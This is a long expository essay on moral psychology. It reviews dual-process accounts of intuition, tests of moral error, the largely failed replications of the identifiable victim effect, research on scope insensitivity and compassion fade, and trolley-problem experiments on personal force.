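According to dual-process theories, people make judgments through both fast, automatic responses and slower, deliberate reasoning. Kahneman and Sunstein (2005), in *Cognitive Psychology of Moral Intuitions*, attribute indignation mainly to the automatic process and note that reflection may or may not override it.

The psychologist Joshua Greene, known for experiments on trolley cases, argues that intuitive moral judgments are unlikely to be right about unfamiliar problems. He compares the mind to a camera with preset modes and a manual mode. The presets are quick and work well for the scenes they were designed for, while manual mode is slower but can handle unusual ones. In his view, automatic moral responses get their reliability from natural selection, culture, or personal trial and error. If none of these has provided enough experience of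 a problem, it would be a "cognitive miracle" for the automatic response to get it right. He therefore recommends relying more on reasoning when a problem is unfamiliar.

Greene thinks this favors consequentialism, but that conclusion needs further argument. Reasoning needs premises, and some premises, such as the claim that five deaths are worse than one, are themselves intuitions.

The philosopher Peter Railton objects that intuitions are not like fixed presets. He draws on research suggesting that the emotional system learns continually by comparing what happens with what it expected. In the simplest model of such learning,

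new expectation = old expectation + a × (outcome − old expectation),

where a is the speed of learning. Suppose a new teacher expects no harm from harsh criticism, so her expectation is 0, but each time she criticizes a pupil, the pupil's distress is an outcome of −10. If a is 0.2, her expectation falls to −2, then to −3.6, and after ten such lessons to about −8.9. By then the thought of harsh words makes her uneasy, even if she can't say why. Railton also thinks that people build up models of how others will react and use them to imagine situations they have never met. If so, an intuition about a new case may contain information that an argument against it has left out.

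But the formula needs an observed outcome, so if the teacher never saw her pupils' distress, her expectation would stay at zero however much harm she did. Someone who votes on a foreign aid budget seldom learns what the money achieved. She does learn what her friends think of her vote, but that could simply train her to share their intuitions. Railton's argument is therefore more convincing for a nurse's intuitions about patients than for a voter's about distant policies. Greene could accept this, since he counts personal experience as a source of reliability. He and Railton differ mainly over how well such learning applies to cases unlike those it came from.

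### What makes a problem unfamiliar

Strangeness is a poor measure of unfamiliarity. A skyscraper would have looked strange to a forager, but fear of heights works well on one.

Researchers could instead count how often a person has faced similar cases and learned how they turned out. A decision about life support would then be familiar to an intensive-care nurse and unfamiliar to most other people. But deciding which cases are similar is difficult, because similarity depends on which features a judgment relies on. A photo of a cow on a beach is much like one of a cow in a pasture for a program that recognizes cows by their shape, but not for one that relies on the grass.

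A better measure of error is whether the cue behind a judgment still predicts what it used to. A family whose babysitter steals has good reason to expect more trouble from her, but a driver's death from an airbag gives a buyer almost no evidence about whether the airbag makes the car safer overall. Researchers could estimate how well each cue predicts, provided they first specify what the moral response is meant to protect.

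Greene also treats disagreement as a warning sign. If people's intuitions about what to do conflict, at least some of those intuitions must be wrong. Disagreement is easy to measure with surveys. But people also disagree about very old questions, such as how harshly to punish a thief, and a whole society can agree on a mistake.

### Three tests of error

Some errors can be found without settling on a moral theory. One test is whether a judgment reverses between separate evaluation, where people judge one option alone, and joint evaluation, where they judge two or more side by side. Sunstein imagines one company that knows its product will kill ten of its ten million customers, and another that knows its product carries a one-in-a-million risk for each of ten million customers. He predicted, without collecting data, that people would punish the first more severely. Since both companies expect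 ten deaths, anyone who punished the first more severely and then saw the two cases together would probably want to change at least one judgment.

If people reverse a judgment when they see the options together, the reversal doesn't show which judgment was wrong. Seeing the options together may draw too much attention to whatever differs between them. Consistency doesn't prove that a judgment is right either. Baron notes that many biases persist when people see both cases side by side.

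A judgment can also conflict with a principle the person holds. The psychologists David Pizarro and Eric Uhlmann suggest calling a moral judgment an error when something the person considers irrelevant has influenced it. Many people say they punish to deter crime, and deterrence calls for larger penalties when wrongdoing is less likely to be detected. If only half of a company's victims are compensated, each award must be twice the harm for the company to pay the full cost of its wrongdoing. Yet in an experiment Sunstein helped to run, changing the chance of detection made no difference to the damages people chose.

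Someone who fails this test can keep the judgment and give up the principle. She may decide that she had cared all along about what wrongdoers deserve. Sometimes giving up the principle is the right choice, as when a committed Nazi feels pity for a victim.

Under the remaining test, the reflective standard, a judgment is an error if the person who made it would give it up after informed reflection. Philip Tetlock and his colleagues asked managers about an employee who had failed to mail a package on time. Liberal and conservative managers both judged the employee more harshly if the consequences were severe. When asked how they would have reacted to mild consequences, the liberals reduced the punishment, while the conservatives thought it right to judge by results. By this test, the same harsh judgment was an error for the liberals but not for the conservatives.

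People can stand by a judgment because they are stubborn or good at finding excuses, and Sunstein warns against treating immunity to embarrassment as proof of being right. Whether people keep a judgment also depends on what they learn before they reflect on it. Opponents of emissions trading may change their minds if they hear only how much money it saves, but may keep their view if they also hear Sandel's argument against it.

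## One identified victim against many unnamed ones

The identifiable victim effect is a tendency to give more help to a specific, described victim than to unnamed or statistical victims with the same need. In 1987, when 18-month-old Jessica McClure fell down a well in Texas, strangers sent her family more than $700,000. That money might have saved hundreds of children if spent on preventive health care, so the response looks like a clear failure to give equal weight to equal lives. However, one case can't show that people generally respond this way, and most researchers who tested the effect on large samples have failed to find it.

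### The first experiments

In 1968 the economist Thomas Schelling observed that the death of a particular person evokes "anxiety and sentiment, guilt and awe", and that most of this feeling disappears when the death is a statistic. For example, a safer road may prevent ten deaths next year, but nobody can say who would have died.

*Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"* (Jenni and Loewenstein, 1997) discusses four possible causes. First, details make an identified victim more vivid. Second, an identified victim is certain to suffer without help, while a statistical victim only might. Third, the identified victim's misfortune has already happened, so people can more easily feel to blame if they don't help. Fourth, an identified victim is the whole group at risk. Jessica was one child out of one, while ten road deaths are a tiny share of a country's drivers. The paper's studies found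 strong support only for the fourth cause.

Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, tested whether people give more to a particular victim even when they know nothing about that person. They gave 76 students $10 each in tokens, and half the students then lost theirs by drawing a card. Each student who kept the tokens could share them with one of the losers, known only by a number. Students who drew the loser's number before deciding how much to share gave $3.42 on average, compared with $2.12 for those who drew it afterwards.

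In a second study, Small and Loewenstein paid 234 people in Pittsburgh $5 each for a survey and handed them a letter from Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds houses. The letter described four needy families. People gave $2.93 on average if the charity had already chosen which family would get the next house and $2.33 if it had not, a difference that was only just statistically significant. Neither group learned which family would get the house.

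In *The identified victim effect*, Kogut and Ritov (2005) also varied the number of victims. They asked just over a hundred students at the Hebrew University how much they would give toward an expensive drug that could save either one sick child or eight. Only some students saw the children's names, ages and photographs. Students offered the most to the single identified child and felt the most distress about that child, but identifying the eight made essentially no difference. Psychologists call the preference for one victim over several with the same need the singularity effect.

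That study used imaginary money, but Kogut and Ritov found a similar pattern with real money. In other experiments, they found that the preference for the single child disappeared when people considered the child and the group side by side. Many donors had therefore made at least one judgment they would want to change, by the test of separate and joint evaluation.

### Thinking harder about Rokia

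Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) asked whether people become more consistent after learning about the effect, in *Sympathy and callousness*. They paid people on and around a Pennsylvania campus $5 for a survey and invited them to give some of the money to Save the Children. Some participants saw a picture of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced severe hunger. Others read figures about hunger in Africa, including the three million children short of food in Malawi.

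In the first experiment, half of the 121 participants began by reading a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to individuals than to statistics. Among those who didn't read the lesson, people who read about Rokia gave $2.83 on average and people who read the figures gave $1.17. Among those who did, the averages were $1.36 and $1.26. The lesson narrowed the gap almost entirely by reducing gifts to Rokia.

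Readers might have taken the lesson as a hint to give Rokia less. A second experiment tested this by telling some of its 99 participants that people give more to individuals and others that people give less to victims described by statistics. The wording made no significant difference.

In the third experiment, 159 people read about Rokia, the figures, or both. They gave an average of $2.38 after reading about Rokia alone, $1.14 after the figures alone, and $1.43 after both. In the fourth, 165 people either did arithmetic or wrote down their feelings about words such as "baby" before reading the appeal. Rokia received an average of $1.19 after arithmetic and $2.34 after the questions about feelings, while gifts to the statistical victims averaged about $1.50 either way. This experiment had no neutral group, so by itself it can't show whether arithmetic lowered gifts to Rokia or attention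 to feelings raised them.

Small and colleagues concluded that deliberation weakens sympathy for an individual but can't create sympathy for a statistic. The evidence about sympathy is weaker than the evidence about donations. In the first experiment, people who read about Rokia and people who read the figures did not differ significantly in how upset, sympathetic and touched they said they felt. The appeals also differed in many ways besides whether they identified a victim. For example, a reader could reasonably think that $5 would do more for one girl than for the 11 million Ethiopians who needed food.

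Moche, Gordon-Hecker and colleagues (2022), in *Thinking, good and bad*, removed some of these differences by comparing one identified child with eight identified children, all of them three-year-olds with cancer. They asked 245 students in Israel and 655 people in Sweden, mostly students, how much they would give if they won a raffle prize worth about $30. Some participants simply decided. Others were told to think hard first and rely only on rational considerations. Others first rated how much four considerations, including the number of children, should matter.

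Israelis who simply decided offered 65 shekels to the single child and 39 to the eight children. Those who deliberated offered 47 and 52. In Sweden, 78 percent of those who simply decided were willing to help the single child and 65 percent the eight, and this gap also disappeared among those who deliberated. The amounts Swedes offered showed no significant effects.

Moche and colleagues' figures give little support to their claim that deliberation lowered the overall willingness to help. Averaged over both appeals, Israelis offered about 52 shekels without deliberation and 49 with it, and Swedes offered 126 and 122 kronor. Gifts to the eight rose slightly in both countries, though never significantly. In Israel, an instruction to think hard raised the share of people willing to help the eight from 73 to 95 percent, although rating the considerations did not. Deliberation may therefore reduce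 the preference for one child without making people much less generous overall. Small and colleagues suggested that deliberation might increase giving in other cases, such as when the victims are foreigners who arouse little immediate sympathy.

### What larger studies found

In 2016, two researchers combined 41 comparisons of identified and unidentified victims from 13 articles. The average correlation between identification and giving was r = .05, which corresponds to a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation. In the first Rokia experiment, where gifts had a standard deviation of about $2, an effect of that size would be about 20 cents, but Small and colleagues found a gap of $1.66.

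Even 20 cents may be an overestimate, because journals are more likely to publish positive results. Suppose 20 small teams test an effect that doesn't exist. One of them will probably get a positive result by chance, and if only that team publishes, the literature will contain only that result. The researchers who combined the 41 comparisons checked for signs of this problem and found little cause for concern.

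Maier, Wong and Feldman (*Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, 2024) analyzed the same studies with further statistical methods and found moderate evidence of publication bias. After correcting for it, they estimated the effect at r = .002, which would be a difference of less than one cent in the Rokia experiment. They calculated that the results were about 15 times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one. The largest study in the set, a field experiment with 12,802 participants, had found a correlation of .004.

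Corrections for missing studies depend on assumptions about which results went unpublished, so new experiments are better evidence. Maier and colleagues ran their own version of the Rokia study and again found no support for the effect. FORRT's atlas, an online record of replications, lists the attempt as failed. Identifying the victim explained 0.0 percent of the variation in giving, with an upper bound of 0.3 percent on the 95 percent confidence interval.

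Another team repeated Kogut and Ritov's experiment with one or eight sick children. They preregistered their analysis and had 1,835 American participants after exclusions. Participants imagined that they had earned $5 and offered an average of about $3. Neither the number of children nor whether they were identified made a significant difference, and the team did not reproduce Kogut and Ritov's finding of extra generosity toward a single identified child.

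Vu, Molho and colleagues (2023), in *Giving (in) to help an identified person*, used real payments and a registered report, in which a journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect data. In their first experiment, with 1,765 people after exclusions, participants could take 60 pence and leave 10 for a poor child, or take 50 and give the child 50. When participants knew what the child would receive, 93 percent chose the equal split if the researchers had already picked a particular child, and 92 percent if the researchers had not. A second experiment compared an undescribed child with one identified by name, age and photograph, and participants were again no more generous to the identified child.

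Because 92 percent of people already chose the generous option, identifying the child could not have increased giving by much. Still, an effect as strong as the one in Small and Loewenstein's laboratory would have raised that figure to about 97 percent. Vu and colleagues also ran a condition in which participants had to click a button to learn what the child would receive, and many chose not to. In that condition, 65 percent made the generous choice for a child already picked and fewer than 60 percent for one not yet picked. Identification may therefore have a small effect where people are less likely to be generous, but this difference was not statistically significant.

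*The Science of Philanthropy Cleanup*, a preprint that René Bekkers and his colleagues released in July 2026, reviews which findings about charitable giving replicate when other researchers test them. Lake (2026) reports in *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* that the review lists the identifiable victim effect among the failures, citing field experiments and a registered report. The findings on asking people for money directly and matching their gifts did replicate. The preprint has not yet been peer reviewed, and its conclusion about the identifiable victim effect draws on existing studies rather than new data.

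### Can the effect be defended?

Defenders can object that people have no reason to report accurately what they would do with imaginary money. This is a fair criticism of the replication with 1,835 Americans, but Kogut and Ritov had also found the effect with imaginary money. Some of the field studies used real money, and so did Vu and colleagues, though with tiny stakes. In the 2016 analysis, the effect was somewhat larger in studies with real gifts (r = .08), but the difference from other studies was not significant, and the figure is not corrected for publication bias.

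The American replication may also have missed an effect because it capped offers at $5. In some conditions, more than a third of participants offered the full amount. The scale was still sensitive enough, however, to detect that participants offered less to children described as Russian than to children described as American.

Another defense is that the pictures were too weak. The replication of the study of sick children used slightly blurred versions of the original photographs, which could have made the children harder to care about. This objection doesn't apply to Small and Loewenstein's experiments, which found an effect without pictures. If the effect appears only with particular photographs, identification is not enough to produce it, and a charity would need to know what makes those photographs work.

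Kogut and Ritov limit their claim to single victims, and the 2016 analysis seems to support them. Identifying one victim was associated with slightly more help (r = .10) and identifying a group with slightly less (r = −.09), so averaging the two could hide a real effect. But the new experiments featuring Rokia, the sick children, and the poor children in Vu and colleagues' study all included a single identified victim, and none found the expected increase.

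These results make a large, general effect very unlikely. The results of the earlier studies varied more than chance alone would explain, so identifying the victim may still matter for some donors or appeals, but nobody has yet correctly predicted which ones.

### What the photograph of Alan Kurdi can show

On September 2, 2015, a three-year-old Syrian boy named Alan Kurdi drowned while his family was trying to reach the Greek island of Kos. Photographs of his body dominated the news around the world. *Brain imaging evidence for why we are numbed by numbers* (Ye, Heldmann and colleagues, 2020) recounts that daily gifts to a Swedish Red Cross fund for Syrian refugees then rose 55-fold.

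A jump that large, coming just when the photographs did, is very unlikely to be an ordinary fluctuation. The photographs and the coverage around them almost certainly caused it. The ratio alone doesn't show how much money people gave, because a 55-fold increase could take a fund from $1,000 a day to $55,000 or from $100,000 a day to $5.5 million.

This event also cannot show whether people gave because there was one identified victim. They saw a shocking picture, heard politicians talk about it, and may have known that their friends were giving. Isolating the effect of a single victim would require knowing what Swedes would have given if newspapers had shown an equally shocking picture of many drowned refugees on the same day. Ye and colleagues contrast Kurdi's death with the drowning of 700 refugees in May 2016, which received much less coverage. But those deaths came almost nine months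 later, when the crisis was no longer new, and no comparable photograph made them famous.

People also remember Kurdi's case because the response was so large. Photographers must have taken pictures of many other suffering children that year, and a fair test would include the pictures that raised almost no money.

Experiments on giving have a different limitation. Researchers ask each participant to read an appeal, so appeals about one victim and about many get roughly equal attention. Newspapers and their readers don't divide their attention equally. If a picture of one child reaches a hundred times as many people as a report about thousands, it can raise far more money even if everyone who sees either one gives the same amount. The response to Kurdi is therefore compatible with the failed replications and only weak evidence against them.

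### What is left for evolution to explain

A natural evolutionary explanation is that sympathy responds to cues from particular people, such as a face or a cry. Foragers never heard reports that three million strangers were hungry, so selection could not shape a response to such reports. On this account, people give more to Rokia because her picture contains some of these cues and the figures contain none.

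Ye and colleagues say that the tendency to understand one person more readily than many is "built into our brains". They scanned 21 young adults listening to 20 short news stories. A brain region involved in taking other people's perspectives was more active during stories about one person than about many, even when the stories were emotionally neutral. The participants had no chance to help anyone, so the scans don't link this activity to giving. Scans of adults also can't show that a response is innate, since a lifetime of stories about individual heroes and victims could produce the same pattern.

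The larger problem is that the evolutionary account explains a difference in giving that the best studies mostly don't find. A printed name and a small picture may be too unlike a crying child to trigger the evolved response, in which case those studies don't count against the account. But the original experiments used similar materials, so their positive results wouldn't support it either. Small and Loewenstein's laboratory result never fitted the account well, because no forager would have recognized a number drawn from a bag as a person in distress.

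Evolution might instead help explain what people pay attention to. If people evolved to be curious about individuals, they may notice and pass on a story about one drowned boy more readily than a report about hundreds of deaths, even if they would give equally in response to both. Researchers could test this by letting people choose which of several equally shocking stories to read or share. If the idea is right, the failure lies partly in how news spreads, and teaching donors about the identifiable victim effect would do little to correct it.

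An evolved preference for named individuals also can't explain why participants in the American replication offered about as much to save one child as to save eight, even when the children had no names or faces.

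## Insensitivity to the number of victims

Scope insensitivity is valuing a benefit or harm with little regard for how many people are affected, as when donors offer as much to save one sick child as to save eight. Writers often conflate it with two other claims. Psychophysical numbing is the tendency to value saving a fixed number of lives less when more people are in danger. Compassion fade is a fall in feeling or giving as the number of victims rises, so that eight children would get less than one child would.

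The psychologist Paul Slovic calls all of this "psychic numbing", a term the psychiatrist Robert Lifton had used in the 1960s for survivors of Hiroshima, who said that they soon stopped feeling anything. In *If I look at the mass I will never act*, Slovic argues that the death tolls of genocides don't move people to act because they don't arouse feeling, and that moral argument and international law have to make up for this.

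These claims need to be kept separate because evidence against one can be evidence for another. For example, if people give $5 whether an appeal describes one hungry girl or a million, their compassion hasn't faded as the number of victims grew, but they are completely insensitive to scope.

### A curve that flattens

Suppose that N deaths seem √N units bad. If 100 people are in danger and a rescue saves them all, the perceived loss falls from √100 = 10 to 0, so the rescue seems worth 10 units. If 10,000 people are in danger and a rescue saves 100, the perceived loss falls from √10,000 = 100 to √9,900, which is about 99.5. Saving the same number of lives then seems worth only about 0.5 units, a twentieth as much.

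This square-root curve produces psychophysical numbing. It also produces scope insensitivity, because 100 times as many deaths seem only 10 times as bad. It can't produce compassion fade, in which concern falls as the number of victims (N) grows, because √N always rises with N.

The numbing also depends on where people start counting. Someone who counts the lives saved from zero values both rescues at √100 = 10. The rescues differ in value only for someone who starts from the number in danger.

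The square root is an illustration, chosen for easy arithmetic. The 20th-century psychologist S. S. Stevens found that many sensations grow as a power of the stimulus. For brightness, some studies found an exponent of 0.5, so a light four times as intense looks twice as bright. Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, cite experiments in which people judged the death tolls of wars with an exponent of 0.32, so a war with nine times the deaths seemed about twice as large. When people saw the same casualties as deaths per day, the exponent rose to 0.99, almost proportional, so it depends on the wording and isn't a constant of human psychology.

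### What people would pay to save birds

The best-known evidence of scope insensitivity comes from a dispute among economists after the oil tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground off Alaska in 1989. They disagreed about how to measure the loss to people who cared about the wildlife but would never see it. One method is contingent valuation, which the Congressional Research Service's *Natural Resources* describes as using surveys to estimate the value people place on public goods simply because those goods exist.

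In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (2010, first issued in 1992), Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues tested contingent valuation by asking separate groups how much they would pay for nets to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migratory birds a year from dying in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. A hundredfold increase in birds raised the payment by a tenth. If payment grew with the square root of the number of birds, it would have risen tenfold. The answers fit a power law with an exponent of about 0.02.

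Exxon, which faced claims for damages, held the copyright to the first edition of the bird study. Economists who defend contingent valuation objected to the survey's methods. The questionnaire also gave the birds as a percentage of the population, ranging from much less than 1 percent to about 2 percent, so anyone who looked at the percentages saw hardly any difference. Shoppers filled in the form at a mall, whereas these economists prefer long personal interviews that describe the good carefully. They also reviewed other surveys that asked separate groups about different quantities. In most of these, the group asked about the larger quantity offered significantly more.

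These replies show that people aren't generally insensitive to quantity. But a survey passes this kind of test if payments rise by more than chance would explain, even if they rise much too slowly. How fast they should rise is disputed. A household that would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds can't be expected to pay $8,000 to save 200,000, and it may reasonably care most about keeping enough birds for the flocks to survive. Both reasons are weaker when a government is paying to save human lives, since the ten-thousandth victim has as much to lose as the first.

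### The same lives in a larger crisis

Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues ran their first experiment during the Rwandan refugee crisis of 1994. They asked 54 students to imagine they were officials of a small country and to compare possible programs in pairs. Two of the programs would each supply clean water and save 4,500 refugees from cholera, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000. The students compared these two programs only with domestic programs for roads or jobs, not with each other. On a scale from −6 to +6, their average preference was +0.45 for the small-camp program and −0.20 for the large-camp program.

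In the second experiment, 162 students rated the benefit of sending a water-purification plane to various camps. The plane would keep about 1,500 people alive each day wherever it went. After excluding students who thought it would save more people in a small camp, Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues found an average rating of 6.46 out of 8 for small camps and 4.54 for large ones. Students would have sent the plane to small camps 93 percent of the time and to large camps 59 percent of the time.

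Fears of riots or disease in the large camps probably don't explain the students' ratings. It would be reasonable to fear that scarce water would start a riot in a large camp, or that refugees there would soon catch cholera again, but only one student in the first experiment mentioned riots. Seven mentioned contagion, some of them as a reason to help the large camp. Such fears should also have lowered ratings most for the large camps with the least water in the second experiment, but those camps' ratings didn't fall the most.

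The third experiment asked 165 students how many lives a treatment would have to save each year to deserve $10 million. For 65 percent of them, the number rose with the disease's death toll. They typically required 9,000 lives for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000. A charity might expect its money to save more people where more are dying, which weakens this result as evidence of numbing. The 28 percent who named the same number for every disease typically required only 100 lives.

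Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, repeated the first two experiments with 4,799 people in the United States and Britain. The airplane study replicated twice. Camp size accounted for 55 percent of the variation in ratings that other factors left unexplained in the original, and for 62 and 24 percent in the replications. The study that compared camps with roads and jobs did not replicate in any of three attempts. Each time, the result was significant in the opposite direction, and people preferred to save 4,500 refugees in the larger camp.

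If people's concern followed a fixed curve, both studies would have found numbing. Ziano and colleagues discuss possible reasons for the reversal, including how people compared the options and whether they put their own country first. The percentages given in the airplane study may also matter. Students read that the plane would raise the share of need met from 5 to 50 percent in the smaller camp but only from 5 to 7 percent in the large one, which made helping the large camp look less effective. The other study gave no such percentages. Compared with a plan for mending roads, a camp of 250,000 may have looked like the more serious emergency.

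### Does concern fall as victims increase?

Compassion fade is the most troubling of the claims because it implies that people help less when more people need help. In *Compassion Fade*, Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014) propose that the effect can start with the second victim. They asked 208 Swedish students how much of 70 kronor they would give to Rokia, to a hungry boy called Moussa, or to both children together. On average, students offered 37.7 kronor to one child and 26.3 to the pair.

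With real money the difference shrank. Another 168 students, who had just earned 70 kronor, gave on average 24.5 to one child and 21.5 to two. This difference is statistically significant only if one rules out in advance that two children might receive more. In another experiment, 107 students each saw appeals for one, two and eight children, and their gifts averaged 24.9, 23.4 and 21.3 kronor. The muscle used for smiling was also most active when they looked at a single child. Västfjäll and colleagues take this activity as a sign of the warm feeling that leads people to give.

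One experiment extended the claim to decisions about deaths with a story about a train leaking poisonous gas. One plan carried even chances of 60 or 40 deaths. About half of the participants preferred a riskier plan with even chances of 150 deaths or none. When one named engineer would die even in the risky plan's better outcome, only 34 percent chose it. With three named engineers, 40 percent did. But many who chose the original gamble said they were drawn by the chance that nobody would die, and the engineer's death removed that chance. The experiment had no version in which one unnamed person died instead, so it can't show that the engineer's name and photograph mattered.

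Hart, Lane and Chinn (2018), in *The elusive power of the individual victim*, looked for the effect in larger samples. They asked 924 Americans how much of a possible $50 prize they would give to help poor single mothers. The appeal featured one woman, five women, millions of women, or one woman and the millions. The number of women made no significant difference to how much people offered, their feelings, their support for government aid or their willingness to volunteer. The researchers again found no difference in a second experiment with 1,085 people, which used nearly identical text about either Rokia or "girls across the East African country of Kenya".

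Participants had only a chance of winning the prize, and people may behave differently with money they already have. Hart and colleagues also note that their experiments could have missed a very small effect. But the experiments would have detected a gap close in size to the one in the first Swedish experiment, and their samples were several times larger.

The results for small groups may depend on how the appeal presents the victims. Dickert, Kleber and colleagues (2016), in *Mental Imagery, Impact, and Affect*, asked 168 people in Bonn about helping one or five hungry children. When the appeal gave the children's names and photographs, offers averaged €64 for one child and €35 for five. Without names or photographs, they averaged €33 for one and €51 for five. Across both kinds of appeal, the number of children made no overall difference. Each group contained only about 40 people, whose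 offers ranged widely, so even these large gaps are uncertain.

On this evidence, concern probably doesn't fall much as the number of victims grows, but it often fails to rise. Giving the same amount however many victims an appeal shows isn't always a moral failure. Twenty kronor buys the same amount of food whether a leaflet shows one child or eight, so a donor who values all the children equally could sensibly give 20 either way. That reasoning doesn't apply to the bird survey, where the payment was supposed to save every bird, or to a choice between two policies that would save different numbers of people at the same cost.

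### Feeling, perception and the lack of a yardstick

Slovic and his colleagues trace these patterns mainly to the limits of feeling. A person can picture one hungry girl and care about her, but can't feel a million times as much for a million girls. Kahneman and his colleagues similarly suggested that people asked about the birds picture a single bird soaked in oil and decide what that picture is worth to them.

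If people feel most easily for one thing at a time, they should give more to a group that looks like one thing. Västfjäll and colleagues found that Swedish students offered 20 kronor to eight unrelated children. They offered 32 kronor, about as much as they gave a single child, when the same eight were described as a family and photographed together. *More for the many*, by Smith, Faro and Burson, reports the same effect for children and for endangered animals that appear to move in unison. But the Swedish students also thought the family needed help more than the unrelated children did, so they may have been responding to greater apparent need.

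A second explanation, which doesn't involve sympathy, is that people may perceive quantities of anything, including deaths, on a compressed scale, just as they notice a candle added to one candle but not to a hundred. This would explain why payments rise too slowly as the number of victims grows, and why the same rescue seems smaller in a larger disaster. It doesn't explain why giving would ever fall as the number of victims grows.

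People may also be unable to tell whether a number is large when they see it alone. The psychologist Christopher Hsee asked people to price one or both of two secondhand dictionaries, one with a perfect cover and the other with a torn cover but twice as many entries. Among people who saw only one dictionary, those shown the one with the perfect cover offered more. People who saw both offered more for the one with more entries. Most people don't know how many entries a dictionary should have, but they can see that a torn cover is a defect.

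### Judging numbers side by side

Comparing separate and joint evaluation can help tell these explanations apart. If people merely lack a reference point for judging a single number, showing them two numbers together should make them much more sensitive to the number of victims. It should help only a little if they can't feel more for many victims than for one, or if they perceive large numbers on a compressed scale.

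Hsee and his colleagues found that people who saw only one appeal offered no more to save 200 polar bears than to save 100. People who saw both appeals offered almost twice as much to save 200. If offers grew with the square root of the number of bears, they would have been about 1.4 times as high for 200 in both cases.

*Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested* (Erlandsson, 2021) reports ten such comparisons with 9,187 participants. In one, a medical project could treat either one identified child or three unnamed children. People who saw only one project rated the two almost equally, at about 80 out of 100 each. People who saw both gave 63 to the project for one child and 87 to the project for three. When other participants had to choose between them, only 13 percent chose the project for one child. *Victim Number Effects in Charitable Giving* (Garinther, Arrow and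 Razavi, 2021) also found, in three online experiments with 1,348 people, that the usual preference for a single victim reversed when people saw the appeals together.

Joint evaluation draws more attention to numbers, but it doesn't always make people favor the larger one. Eighty percent of Erlandsson's participants chose to treat four patients now rather than six in a year, although the two projects had received similar ratings from people who saw only one of them. In joint evaluation, people seem to put number first only when the competing feature is one they think shouldn't matter much, such as whether a victim has a name.

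Psychophysical numbing is harder to remove. Erlandsson compared a project that could treat all 6 patients with a disease and one that could treat 6 out of 100. The averages were 79 and 44 when people saw one project, and still 80 and 57 when they saw both. People can judge a proportion without a comparison, because six out of six is obviously the best possible result. This explains why the proportion has so much influence on people who see one project, but not why it still influences people who see both.

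Part of the answer may be that when both projects treat six people, choosing six out of six doesn't reduce the number treated. When the first project could treat only 4 out of 4 and the other still treated 6 out of 100, 46 percent chose the four. That share was too close to half to distinguish from an even split, but it means many people would treat two fewer patients in order to treat everyone with a disease. Students were similarly divided in Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues' first experiment. Nearly all agreed that both water programs would save the same number of refugees, yet 44 percent said it was better to save them in the smaller camp, while 42 percent had no preference.

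People who prefer to help the smaller camp are mistaken by a moral standard that gives equal weight to equal lives. By the reflective standard, the verdict varies. A donor who gives no more to three children than to one, and corrects this on seeing both appeals, has made an error by her own standards. But it may not be an error if she sees both camps and still wants to finish the job in one of them.

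Only the explanation based on feeling needs an evolutionary history of morality. If sympathy evolved to respond to particular people in small communities, it might well be strongest for one person and have no response suited to a million. Compassion fade would be the best evidence for this explanation, but it has the weakest support in large studies. A compressed sense of quantity may also have evolved, since small changes often matter more to an animal than large ones, but it would affect judgments of brightness and money as much as judgments of lives. Shoppers who have never counted waterfowl can't say whether 20,000 is a lot, and their inexperience explains this without any appeal to evolution.

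## Harm at a distance and through machines

Some psychologists think our reluctance to injure others evolved mainly in response to direct bodily attack, because that was how people usually killed each other in the ancestral setting. If they are right, the reluctance should be weak when someone causes the same death with a switch, a missile or an instruction. *How should we be moral?* (Why Evolution Is True, 2013) describes a version of this idea, shared by Greene and Singer, in which natural selection favored quick rules of thumb that may no longer give the best answers.

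Some forms of killing from a distance are old. Early humans hunted with wooden spears at least 200,000 years ago, and some living foragers use arrows and poison. But an archer can usually see the person he shoots, while someone who fires a missile may not. The hypothesis therefore depends on which feature of an attack people respond to, such as being near the victim, touching him, or using their own strength.

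### The switch and the footbridge

In the best-known cases for studying this, which philosophers invented, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch case, a bystander can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In the footbridge case, the bystander can save the five only by pushing a man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Most people approve of turning the trolley and disapprove of pushing the man, although each act kills one person and saves five. Greene thinks that pushing provokes a stronger automatic, emotional response.

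The cases differ in at least two ways. On the footbridge, the man's death is a means to saving the five, because his body stops the trolley. On the side track, the death is a side effect, since the plan would still work if nobody were there. The bystander on the footbridge also uses personal force, meaning that his own muscles generate the force that acts directly on the victim. Pushing someone with a pole counts as personal force, but shooting them doesn't, because an explosion drives the bullet.

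Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009), in *Pushing Moral Buttons*, varied these features separately. In public places in New York and Boston, they paid people $3 to read about a bystander called Joe and a workman whose backpack makes him heavy enough to stop a trolley. Each participant read one version and rated on a nine-point scale how acceptable Joe's action was.

| How Joe causes the death | Personal force | Harm intended | Mean rating |
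|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes the man off the bridge by hand | Yes | Yes | 3.89 |
| Pushes him off with a pole | Yes | Yes | 4.15 |
| Drops him through a trapdoor, using a switch next to him | No | Yes | 5.14 |
| Drops him through a trapdoor, using a distant switch | No | Yes | 5.02 |
| Pushes him off the bridge to reach a switch that turns the trolley | Yes | Yes | 4.98 |
| Knocks him off by accident while running to that switch | Yes | No | 6.25 |
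| Turns the trolley onto a loop, where the man's body stops it | No | Yes | About 5.9 |
| Turns the trolley onto a loop, where a weight behind the man stops it | No | No | About 5.9 |

Ratings did not differ significantly between the nearby switch and the distant one, and touching the man made no significant difference either. Replacing the pole with a switch raised the average rating by about one point, or 0.4 of a standard deviation. Answers to a yes-or-no question showed a similar pattern. In his 2013 book *Moral Tribes*, Greene reports that 31 percent approved of pushing the man by hand and 63 percent approved of dropping him with the distant switch.

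A smaller experiment with 91 people found the same thing in a story about an overloaded speedboat. Participants judged it about equally bad to push a passenger overboard by hand or with an oar, and less bad to accelerate so that he fell out.

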